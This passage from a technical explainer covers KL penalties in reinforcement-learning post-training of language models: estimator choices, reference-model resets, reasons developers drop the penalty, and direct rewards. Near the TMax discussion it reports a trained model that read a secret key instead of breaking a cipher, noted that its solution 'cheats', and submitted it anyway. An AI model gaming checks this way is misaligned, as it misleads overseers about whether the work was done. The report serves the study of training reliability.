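A model may also have to apply what it learned under instructions that training never used. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to follow a route described in text by answering with compass directions such as "north", then tested it with prompts that asked for "left" and "right" instead. Both training methods started from the same model, which chose the correct action 80.8% of the time under the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while further supervised training reduced it to 1.3%. In a card game where the value of face cards changed, the starting score of 11.5% rose to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with supervised training.

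The fall to 1.3% suggests that the model had lost the ability to adapt its answers to the prompt, more than that it had forgotten how to navigate. But reinforcement learning had advantages here besides on-policy data, since the model received feedback from a checker and could try again. In the card game, performance under the new rule improved by 5.99 points with ten attempts but only 0.48 with one.

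Reinforcement learning also depended on a good starting model. Without any supervised training, the model wrote long, rambling responses, the grader could extract nothing from them, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning also could not restore the flexibility of a checkpoint that supervised training had already overfitted to compass directions. Supervised training is not always worse, however. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that small models trained on a stronger model's responses can reason as well as or better than models trained with reinforcement learning.

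Fluency is a clearer example of unrewarded behaviour. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a Norwegian assistant but had no conversations by native speakers. They started with a model trained on a large amount of Norwegian text, trained it on 1,000 English conversations to teach it the form of a reply, and then used reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts. Another language model scored the replies for qualities such as correctness and safety, without an explicit criterion for fluency.

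Five native speakers preferred the trained model's Norwegian to that of a model trained on machine-translated replies in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and to the judge's own Norwegian in 91.8%. In a longer run, an automatic fluency score started at 87.5%, because the model sometimes replied in English, then rose to about 93% within 50 steps and stayed there. The researchers also tried eight judges, whose own fluency scores ranged from 39% to 84%, and every resulting model scored between 92% and 94%.

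So a model can keep a quality that its reward doesn't explicitly measure and that its judge lacks. But the researchers used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 and did not report a run without one. The training prompts were in Norwegian, so the penalty applied to the behaviour they were measuring. A closer test of the problem with letters would be to train the model on mathematics in English and then check its Norwegian.

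### Losses after reasoning training

Training on reasoning sometimes damages other abilities. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models that accept images with the models they came from, and found that the reasoning versions were generally worse at perception. The reasoning models had different kinds of training, some of it supervised, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

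In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on visual reasoning problems with no KL penalty. Its score for picking out objects in images fell from 65.13 to 57.58, and its score for recognising text fell from 39.49 to 38.55. It improved on the other seven benchmarks, including one that uses questions about photographs taken by blind people. A developer who looked only at the average score would have missed the two declines.

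Some apparent losses of ability may be failures to format the answer correctly. Vision-R1-7B, one of the reasoning models in the comparison, scored exactly 0 on a multiple-choice test about science diagrams, lower than guessing would score. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), supervised training on 5,000 mathematics examples cut a model's score on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, from 43.4% to 10.1%, also well below chance. In both cases, the grader most likely could not find an answer in the expected form, which is still a failure for users who need that form.

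To check for deeper changes, Shenfeld and colleagues compared each trained model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's. A similarity score of 1 would mean that training had not changed which paragraphs the model treats as similar. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training.

Phan and colleagues argue that a KL penalty computed on the current task cannot guarantee that a model keeps its wider knowledge. They are right that there is no guarantee, for the reason given at the start of this section. But their only run with a penalty also included general data, so they did not test how much such a penalty helps in practice on its own.

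### Covering other prompts

The oldest remedy is to keep training on ordinary text. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, by adding a term to the objective:

J(π) + γ · E[ln π(x)],

where x is a passage from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight. The term falls steeply if the model begins to give ordinary human text a very low probability. Lambert explains that OpenAI added it to repair losses on public language benchmarks. It did not replace the KL penalty. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, human ratings were poor with a penalty weight of either 0 or 2 even with pretraining text in the mix, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

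Web text offers limited protection for replying in the requested layout and stopping after the answer, because models mostly learn these habits in later training and the pretraining data contains few examples of them. A more direct method is to compute the KL penalty on a second set of prompts, such as requests for letters. This takes computing time to generate responses from the policy, but the developer needs only those responses and their probabilities under both models, not correct answers. In the example of numbered steps, making letters 10% of the prompts would raise the average divergence from 0.006 to 0.046 nats. The penalty would still not cover a change in how the model writes poems if none of the prompts ask for one.

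Developers can also replay general data by mixing tasks from other areas into training, with their own rewards or example answers. Phan and colleagues compared several versions of this. MMMU-Pro, in the last column, tests reasoning about images across academic subjects.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Picking out objects | Recognising text | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.13 | 39.49 | 25.55 |
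| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 33.87 |
| Equal mix with general data | 65.18 | 38.06 | 31.91 |
| Equal mix and KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 65.08 | 39.56 | 29.59 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 34.15 |

Unsurprisingly, replay alone restored the ability to pick out objects, since the general data included practice at locating them. It did not restore text recognition, even though the data covered that too. Adding the penalty restored text recognition but lowered the MMMU-Pro score by 2.3 points.

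RECAP, the researchers' own method, replays the same kinds of data but keeps adjusting the weight of each objective. The weight is proportional to exp[(c + i)/5], where c is the ratio of the objective's earlier loss to its recent loss and i measures how much the loss fluctuates. Weight therefore shifts from a format reward that the model has already mastered to objectives that are still improving or unstable. RECAP had the best score in every column, but the adjustment changes the weights only slightly late in training. With c at 1 for both, an accuracy objective with i at 0.3 gets only about 6% more weight than a format objective with i at 0. Any benefit from the adjustment would have to come mostly from earlier in training, when the objectives improve at very different rates.

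Replay can also prevent losses within the trained task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks problems that a model learns to solve but later fails in the same run. Training again on the model's earlier successful responses preserved more of these solutions than ordinary GRPO did, in both mathematics and programming. But those responses all answer training prompts, so this form of replay does not directly protect letters.

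## How is the penalty computed and set?

The protection described so far depends on the training program penalising KL(π ‖ π_ref), and some programs don't. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, cite as examples two open-source libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, and the published pseudocode for GRPO. A developer can therefore set β and monitor the KL divergence while training with a different penalty from the one in the formula, or with none.

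### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, and there are too many to enumerate. Programs instead estimate it from the responses the policy has just written, adding up one term per token, as the chain rule permits. Computing a term exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both the policy and the reference model. Typical vocabularies have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens (Zhang and Ba, 2026, *EMA Policy Gradient*), and storing that many numbers for every position takes too much memory, so most programs keep only the probability each model gives to the token the policy chose.

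Let ρ be the chosen token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimates:

- k1 = ln ρ
- k2 = ½ (ln ρ)²
- k3 = ln ρ + 1/ρ − 1

k1 is the logarithm from the definition, so its average is exactly right. But it is negative whenever the policy picks a token that the reference model considers more likely, and averages over small samples can be negative too, which a true KL divergence never is. The extra part of k3, 1/ρ − 1, averages zero over tokens that the policy samples. Adding it leaves the average unchanged, removes much of the noise and keeps every value at or above zero.

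Suppose the next token has two options, one that leads to a tidy layout and one that leads to an untidy layout. The policy gives each option a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives the tidy one 0.9 and the untidy one 0.1.

| Estimate | If the policy picks tidy | If it picks untidy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

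The true divergence is 0.51 nats. k1 and k3 both average that, but k3 varies much less, and k2 is too high.

Schulman tested the estimates on pairs of bell curves. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. With a true divergence of 0.5, k2 was 25% too high, while k3 was unbiased (right on average) and the least noisy. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that this holds only when the two distributions are close, because the variance of k3 can be infinite when they differ a lot.

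### A good estimate can give a bad gradient

Training doesn't need the value of the divergence so much as its gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. A program can apply an estimate k in two places:

- **In the reward.** The program subtracts β · k from the score and treats the result as a fixed number, which multiplies ∇ ln π like any other reward. InstructGPT used k1 this way.
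- **In the loss.** The program adds β · k to the quantity that training minimises and differentiates k itself. GRPO uses k3 this way.

A change in the parameters affects the average of k twice, by changing which tokens the policy samples and by changing k for each of them. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[k · ∇ ln π] + E[∇k].

Placing k in the reward supplies only the left-hand part, and placing it in the loss supplies only the right-hand part.

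When k1 is in the loss, the reference model's probability is a constant and disappears on differentiation, leaving ∇k1 = ∇ ln π. This gradient averages to zero, by the same cancellation as for text after a first boxed answer. So, whatever the value of β, k1 in the loss does not keep the model close to the reference model on average and only adds noise. k1 in the reward therefore supplies the entire gradient of the KL penalty.

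Differentiating k2 gives ln ρ · ∇ ln π, the same term k1 contributes in the reward, so k2 in the loss has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − 1/ρ) · ∇ ln π. Liu and colleagues show that 1 − 1/ρ is a first-order approximation of ln ρ, accurate only when ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 1.1, 1 − 1/ρ is 0.091 and ln ρ is 0.095, but at ρ = 5 they are 0.8 and 1.61.

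For the layout example, this is the average push back towards the reference model, per unit of β, on the log-odds of the untidy option:

| Penalty | Push |
|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.55 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.55 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.55 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.15 |

The push from k3 varies widely between samples, which these averages don't show. Suppose training has raised the untidy option's probability to 99.9%. The average push from k3 in the loss is then 0.9, about 100 times the correct 0.009. Nearly all of it comes from the one sample in a thousand in which the policy still picks tidy, where the multiplier 1 − 1/ρ is −899. In the other 999 samples the multiplier is 0.9, compared with 2.3 for k1 in the reward. A batch without that rare sample therefore restrains the untidy layout less than the developer intended, while a batch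 with it can change the model abruptly.

Tang and Munos show that putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The best policy under either direction keeps the reference model's proportions among responses with equal rewards, as described earlier, so for a single decision the reversal would not by itself spoil the formatting. But it does change the effect of a given β. In the earlier worked example, a β of 0.25 raised accuracy from 30% to 96%, while with the reversed penalty the same β raises it only to 84%.

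The preservation result no longer strictly applies to responses of many tokens, because the token-by-token sum of k3 gradients is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

### Choices that affect later tokens

A token can lead to divergence long after it, but a loss computed separately for each token leaves out this effect. The multiplier for a token in the full gradient is the sum of ln ρ for that token and all later ones, while in a token-by-token loss with the correct gradient at each position, the multiplier is only the token's own ln ρ.

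This affects how strongly the penalty discourages the policy from continuing past its answer. Suppose the policy continues half the time and the reference model 10% of the time, so ln ρ for continuing is 1.6. Suppose the extra text then diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.05 nats per token for 100 tokens, or 5 nats in total. The decision to continue has an average multiplier of 1.6 + 5 = 6.6 in the full gradient, but only 1.6 in the token-by-token loss. The two are equal only if the extra text doesn't diverge from what the reference model would have written.

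k1 in the reward includes these later effects, but k2 in a token-by-token loss does not. Liu and colleagues prove that the two have the same gradient, but their proof treats a whole response as a single action.

Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the token-by-token version for reasoning models. They argue that the full version penalizes early tokens too heavily in long responses when the rewards are already reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, which penalizes whole responses, averaged 10.6% across seven test sets, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO, but the gap may reflect other differences between the two methods.

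### What the choice does to a trained model

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tests k1 and k3 in both places, and its results favour k1 in the reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens and β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They tested both models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the models had not trained on.

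| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, with the best scores |
| k3 in the loss | Stable, with lower scores |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at some values |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

When training with k1 in the loss was stable, Qwen did about as well as with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. But every Qwen run with k1 in the loss collapsed when the researchers made four updates from each batch of responses instead of one. Liu and colleagues found k1 in the loss harmless in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training curves with β at 0.5 were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty.

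The layout example helps explain the collapse with k3 in the reward. Because k3 is positive for underused tokens as well as overused ones, it can penalise a return to the reference model's habits. If the policy is untidy 90% of the time, k3 is 1.3 for an untidy choice and 5.8 for a tidy one, so the penalty discourages the tidy layout further. It favours the tidy layout only while the untidy share is below about 73%. A developer who moved GRPO's estimate from the loss to the reward, expecting the same protection, could therefore make the model lose a habit faster.

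With β at 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6.2% higher on mathematics with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19.1% higher on the science questions. Llama scored 15.9% higher on mathematics and 3.7% higher on science. These are relative improvements, not percentage points. Raising β lowered both models' scores under both penalties.

That last result complicates the comparison. The same β gives a different penalty strength in the two versions, so k3 in the loss might have caught up at a β below 0.05, the lowest value tested in these runs. A further test, which added k3 to both the reward and the loss, makes bias a more convincing explanation. This version supplies both parts of the gradient (0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55 in the layout example). With β at 0.1, it also beat k3 in the loss alone, and it did best of all on the science questions.

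The researchers also measured entropy and the reversed divergence during training, but neither explained the difference in scores. Their results show that the choice of estimator affects what a model learns and keeps, but they did not report formatting, language or stopping, so we can't tell how much it affects the behaviours that a final-answer reward ignores. Liu and colleagues provide slightly more relevant evidence, since k2 in the loss kept the policy nearer the reference model than k3 did in their runs, and response lengths varied less.

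All these formulas assume the current policy wrote the responses. Programs often update the model several times on one batch, or generate new responses while training continues, so the text comes from a slightly older policy. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the average of k3 on such text is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of the KL divergence. A program can correct for this by weighting each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. Liu and colleagues say programs with the penalty in the loss commonly omit this step.

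*Comedy* tested this case too, with responses up to ten updates old and β at only 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, and adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilised it. The other two versions were unstable here as well.

Several fixes are simple. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the value of k3 but applies the gradient of k2. Zhang and Ba compute the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens (32 in their main runs) and estimate the rest from a sample. With a moving reference model, switching from k3 to this method, with the divergence taken in the reversed direction, raised the average on the search task from 34.8% to 42.3%.

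### Choosing β

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the current divergence is 9 and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises to 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. If the divergence were 5.4 nats, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall to 0.099. Because of the limit, β takes about 35 updates to double even when the divergence stays far above target.

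The controller holds the total divergence steady but, as with any KL budget, it has no effect on which behaviours change.

According to Lambert, developers have since gone back to small fixed values, or to no penalty at all in many recipes for reasoning models. Open Instruct uses 0.05 in the loss, and TRL's developers have deleted its controller. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a correctly computed penalty, a coefficient of 0.05 means that each extra nat of KL divergence cancels out a gain of five percentage points in accuracy.

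In GRPO, though, the rate also varies from question to question. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides the reward term by the group's standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty in the loss. In the earlier group with two correct responses out of eight, the reward counts 2.3 times as much, so a β of 0.05 acts like about 0.022. If all eight are correct, the reward has no effect on the update and only the penalty remains. The penalty therefore protects the unrewarded behaviours most strongly on questions the model has already mastered.

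### Moving the reference model

A penalty measured against a fixed reference model eventually limits how much more a policy that has already learned a lot can learn. Some developers therefore periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues write that ProRL, a method for long training runs, uses such resets to avoid the loss of performance that a KL penalty can cause.

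After a reset, the penalty also no longer counts earlier drift. If a fault starts in 1% of responses and its log-odds rise by 1 in each period between resets, it affects 60% of responses after five periods.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with the fault | 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% | 36% | 60% |
| Nats since the last reset | – | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

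Each period adds at most about 0.12 nats, but the final policy is 2.1 nats from the original model on this fault alone. A developer who resets the reference model can still keep a copy of the original and measure the divergence from it too.

Zhang and Ba update the reference model gradually instead of all at once. Every ten steps, its parameters become 99% of their old values plus 1% of the policy's. After 1,000 steps, the starting model still contributes about 37%. On a set of olympiad problems, a small reasoning model trained this way scored 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. The same objection applies, since the reference model will follow the policy if the policy drifts slowly enough.

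### Reading the KL curve

Most training programs plot the estimated divergence during training. Lambert says a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A rise alone is not a cause for alarm. In Lambert's example of a healthy run, which trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β set to 0, the reward climbed over about a million responses while the divergence rose and then fluctuated.

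The KL curve doesn't show what has changed in the responses. A rise of 1 nat could come from the accuracy gain in the earlier worked example or from a fault spreading from 10% of responses to 69%. A flat curve is no more informative if a controller is adjusting β to keep it flat. β is then more useful to watch, because a steady rise in β means that the policy would otherwise be moving further from the reference model.

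A failure to stop is particularly easy to miss. If the reference model stops at a given point 99.9% of the time and the policy always continues, the KL estimate summed over the response rises by 6.9 nats, but the average over 1,000 tokens rises by only 0.007. With the k3 estimator, a sudden spike could also mean that the policy stopped correctly. If it still stops there once in a thousand times, k3 is about 5.9 when it continues and about 991 when it stops.

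Developers can learn more from the same data by splitting the sum by position. The divergence at the first token would help reveal a change of language, and the divergence just after the boxed answer would help reveal a change in stopping. This still shows only that the policy differs from the reference model, not whether the difference is an improvement, because a base model also diverges when it learns to stop.

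It takes less work to measure the behaviours directly, by tracking the share of responses that end with a stop token, the number of tokens after the answer, the share of words in the user's language and the share of responses that pass a format check. The same measurements on the reference model provide a baseline, and prompts from outside the training set cover behaviour that the KL curve leaves out. In a sample of 500 responses, a fault whose rate has risen from 1% to 3% should appear about 15 times instead of 5.

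## Why have many developers dropped the penalty, and what do they use instead?

Many recent recipes set β to 0, which removes the penalty. Some developers say models improve faster without it, and in long training runs with tools they have had more trouble with other causes of collapse. Neither point shows that a model will keep its formatting, language or stopping behaviour without some protection. To keep these behaviours, developers can reward them directly, repair them in a later stage of training, or train the finished model to imitate its own earlier versions.

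### Which recipes have dropped it

Open projects on reasoning models dropped the penalty early. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero, a public replication of DeepSeek's approach from February 2025, as using simple rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. DAPO also omitted the penalty that year. By 2026 the choice needed little justification. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0 "following recent advances" and cites DAPO as a precedent.

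Developers of much larger models have done the same. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives "to accelerate RL improvement" as the reason for removing the penalty. According to Lambert, the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no penalty and no reference model.

Not all developers have dropped the penalty. ProRL kept it and periodically reset the reference model, and some developers use a penalty only at the start of a run.

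The most informative case is *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), because its developers tried training both with and without the penalty. They trained Qwen models to carry out tasks through a computer's command line. Their software was based on Open Instruct, which normally uses a β of 0.05, but they set β to 0. Lambert, one of the researchers, says in a lecture that a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, though he gives no figures for either effect.

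The team found other ways to prevent collapse, which had ended many of its runs after about 300 steps. It computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, sampled more responses per task and made the simulated computers more reliable. Reducing noise from those computers could by itself allow smooth training up to 1,000 steps instead of a collapse at 300. If unreliable software causes a collapse, a KL penalty only limits the damage, so it made sense to fix the software.

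### Do the reasons apply to unrewarded behaviours?

The penalty plausibly slows training, but the penalised objective itself doesn't explain why. With β at 0.05, the best policy under that objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the reference model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts, that policy would answer it correctly 99.8% of the time. So if a small penalty lowers the reward in practice, the cause is probably in the training process: noisy estimates, shared parameters, or too few steps.

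Long reasoning is a partial exception, because the penalty adds up over tokens. Suppose that a new way of reasoning diverges from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token, roughly the effect of raising one option's probability from 10% to 14.5%. Over 10,000 tokens this comes to 100 nats. With β at 0.05 the penalty is 5, five times the reward for a correct answer, so the policy can't gain enough reward to make up for reasoning this way. With β at 0.001 the penalty is only 0.1, so long reasoning is a much weaker argument for dropping it.

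A reference model also takes up memory and computing time. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, so a second copy at two bytes per parameter would occupy about 1.5 terabytes, and the training program would have to run every response through it. These demands evidently aren't prohibitive, since Z.ai uses several earlier versions of the model in its last stage of training.

*RAGEN-2*, which studies models that act over several steps, raises a different objection. When the responses to a question earn nearly the same reward, the reward has little influence on the update, and regularisation terms such as the KL penalty can dominate it. The model may then fall back on fixed templates that look varied but hardly depend on the question. The same mechanism explains why GRPO's penalty, as noted earlier, acts most strongly on questions the model has already mastered, since its responses to them earn nearly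 the same reward.

The most common reason given for dropping the KL penalty is that it is less needed when automatic checks supply the reward. The penalty was partly a defence against policies exploiting errors in a learned reward model, and Lambert argues that automatic checks are much less prone to this problem. But this depends on the quality of the checks. Ivison and colleagues had another AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, examine their 14,601 training tasks. It judged that 76.4% had a check too weak to confirm that the task was complete, and that another 10.9% made the answer or the tests available to the model from the start. It found no problem in only 7.7%.

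Repairing the tasks helped. On Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of command-line work, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% before training, 59.8% after training on the original tasks and 65.6% after training on the repaired ones. The trained model still cheated occasionally. In one test, it read the secret key instead of breaking the cipher, wrote that its solution "cheats", and submitted it anyway. The test's own check gave it no credit.

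Even a checker that nobody could fool would not address the original worry, because it would still give the run-on response full marks. A model exploits a checker when it gets a high score without a correct answer, but its formatting and language can change while its answers stay correct. Dymetman writes that without the penalty the objective "makes no reference to the base model", which risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training.

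Dropping the penalty makes these losses possible, but they don't necessarily follow. On-policy training tends to keep a model near its starting point anyway, as the experiments on forgetting showed, and TMax adds further evidence. The researchers trained their model with one harness, the software that passes commands between a model and a computer, and tested it with three others that used different prompts and command formats.

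| Harness | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 49.4 | 65.6 | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0 | 42.7 | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9 | 57.8 | 12.9 |
| Terminus-2 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 8.2 |

The model improved with all three of the others, despite having no KL penalty. It would have done worse with them if it had lost the ability to follow unfamiliar formats. The gain was smallest with Terminus-2, whose format small models have particular trouble with, so the training may have favoured the familiar format a little. The same model also improved on competition mathematics. However, all these tests measure completed tasks or correct answers, so they would not detect a change in tone or in the language of the reasoning.

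### Does limiting drift have to limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller offer a more fundamental argument against restraint. Their third theorem concerns language drift, LD(π), their measure of distance from human text. For any limit ε on drift, they prove, there is a looser limit δ that allows a strictly higher expected reward. The proof has four steps:

1. The policy with the highest reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, which this policy never does, so its drift is infinite.
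2. Take the best policy whose drift is at most ε. Since its drift is finite, it can't be the policy from step 1, and its expected reward is lower.
3. Mix a small share of the policy from step 1 into it. The expected reward rises.
4. The drift of the mixture must exceed ε, because otherwise the mixture would have been the better choice in step 2. Set δ equal to that drift.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't both prevent language drift and maximise reward, so keeping a model's reasoning readable may reduce its performance.

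The proof is sound, but the drift in step 1 comes from the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a policy is more accurate than they are but words each answer exactly as people who give that answer would. Its drift then depends only on the two accuracies. The table gives the drift for this question and for a hard one that people get right 1% of the time.

| Policy's accuracy | Drift if people are right 90% of the time | Drift if people are right 1% of the time |
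|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.14 nats | 4.5 nats |
| 99.9% | 0.37 nats | 6.8 nats |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 nats | 13.6 nats |

Drift grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, as the theorem implies, but a person might have written any of the responses in the table. Limiting drift can also reduce accuracy only slightly. On the easier question, a limit of 0.37 nats lowers the best possible accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

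Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a shift in the answers alone, with the same reasoning text, can produce the divergence, but they argue that this is still language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. A model that kept the same reasoning but gave right answers would be writing faulty arguments followed by correct conclusions, so its words would no longer mean what they appear to mean.

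This reply works only if the mix of reasoning stays the same. A model could instead write, nearly every time, the sound argument that one person in a hundred would write, and a reader could follow all of its reasoning. The right-hand column shows this case, where drift is large because the model is much better than people at the problem. So the theorem shows that a model can't have the highest reward and also match the whole range of human answers, but it doesn't show that better reasoning must be harder to read.

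The theorem also doesn't establish how steep the trade-off is. Sullivan and Koller say some tasks may need only minimal drift to reach an acceptable reward. They did not test the theorem experimentally, but they suggest it may explain why DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced R1's performance. The trade-off was clearer in the experiments on Ukrainian questions, but the model there was better at solving problems in English, which is enough to explain the result without the theorem.

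The result also does not apply to the KL penalty developers normally use, which measures divergence from a reference model and in the opposite direction. In that direction, as shown earlier, a policy that is always right can have a finite divergence and still word its correct answers as the reference model does.

### Penalties that fade or make exceptions

Some developers compromise between a constant penalty and none. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains models to turn questions into database queries. When a small Gemma 4 model was trained without a penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy soon levelled off. A later run used a β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept improving well past the point where the first run had levelled off.

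A small penalty lowered the reward in TMax but raised final accuracy here, so its effect on performance evidently depends on the task and the point in training. This schedule does very little to protect habits, though. A switch of language that adds 4.5 nats would reduce the reward by about 0.02 in the first 40 steps, by 0.0045 in the next 40, and by nothing after that. The schedule gives the model time to explore, but it doesn't protect any habit that begins to change after step 80.

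*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) instead relaxes the penalty at tokens where the starting model was less certain. It multiplies the penalty at each token by c^k, where c measures the starting model's certainty from 0 to 1 and k is a setting. On an arithmetic task with longer numbers than the model had seen before, values of k from 10 to 500 did slightly better than an ordinary penalty when averaged over nine runs, though the margins of error were wide. With k at 10,000, performance dropped drastically.

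The effect on unrewarded behaviours depends on how certain the model was about them. With k at 500, the penalty keeps 61% of its strength where the model's certainty is 0.999, but practically none where it is 0.9. A model that had almost always stopped at a given point would therefore still be penalised for continuing, while a layout it merely preferred would lose its protection. The researchers expect the best range of k to differ on other problems, because their model was extremely confident at nearly every token.

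### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Developers who drop the reference model often keep another kind of restraint. Large training systems generate responses with one program and compute updates with another. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token, and the generating program may also be several updates behind. Lambert argues that these gaps have become the main cause of failure in long tasks with tools, ahead of distance from the starting model. In TMax, instability was absent in tasks of fewer than 5 turns and increased in tasks of more than 10.

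Such a gap can ruin a run quickly. *GLM-5* reports that some fast versions of one internal operation did not always return the same result, and that they caused performance to drop drastically after only a few steps. Entropy also fell sharply at the same time.

The usual defence is to leave a token out of the update if the two programs assign it probabilities that are too different. In its reasoning stage, *GLM-5* divides the token's probability under the training program by its probability under the generating program, and drops the token if the ratio falls outside the range from 0.5 to 2. TMax uses DPPO, which instead applies a threshold of 0.1 to the difference between the two probabilities, so the two rules can drop different tokens.

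| Probability when generated | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference | GLM-5's rule | TMax's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.002 | Drop | Keep |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.2 | Keep | Drop |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.01 | Keep | Keep |

The last row is the one that matters for formatting. Suppose each update raises the log-odds of a fault by 0.01, which changes its probability by at most 0.0025. TMax allows responses to be up to four updates old, so the difference never exceeds about 0.01, a tenth of the threshold. The rule would therefore remove no tokens, yet the fault would spread from 1% of responses to 60% over the 500 steps of a TMax run.

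Qu and colleagues give a result that shows what happens over many such steps in an ideal case. If every update maximises the reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the previous policy, then after t updates

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(t · r(y) / τ),

where π₀ is the starting policy. This is the formula for the best policy under an ordinary penalty, with β equal to τ/t. With τ at 5, for example, the policy after 20 updates is the one that a β of 0.25 would give, and after 5,000 updates it is the one for a β of 0.001. The restraint relative to the start keeps weakening, although every individual step is as cautious as the first.

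In this ideal case, responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so formatting would survive. When habits drift in real training, a penalty against a fixed reference model keeps pulling them back, but a limit relative to the latest policy does not, because that policy already includes the changed habits.

### Rewarding the behaviour directly

A developer who wants tidy answers can reward them directly, which gives much more control than a weak KL penalty. Suppose the reference model is tidy 90% of the time and the developer adds 0.1 to the reward of every tidy response. A policy that stops producing tidy responses then loses 0.09 in average reward. A KL penalty with β at 0.001 would reduce its reward by only 0.0023, and β would have to be about 0.04 to match the 0.09 loss. The explicit reward also encourages an increase from 90% to 100% tidy, which the KL penalty discourages.

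Distance from the reference model is only a stand-in for quality, because improvements and faults both count toward it. This is the main argument for measuring the desired behavior directly instead of keeping the model close to where it started. DeepSeek's language reward and the penalties for a missing ending are examples of direct measurement.

*GLM-5* applies it most broadly, in a general stage that follows the training on reasoning and tools. One set of rewards covers basic correctness, including factual errors, failures to follow instructions and language that isn't fluent. Another concerns empathy and a natural style, and further rewards are specific to tasks such as writing, translation and role play. Z.ai combines three ways of scoring:

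- Fixed rules are precise, but cover only what a rule can express.
- Reward models that output a score are efficient and give consistent signals, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them.
- Language models that write an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

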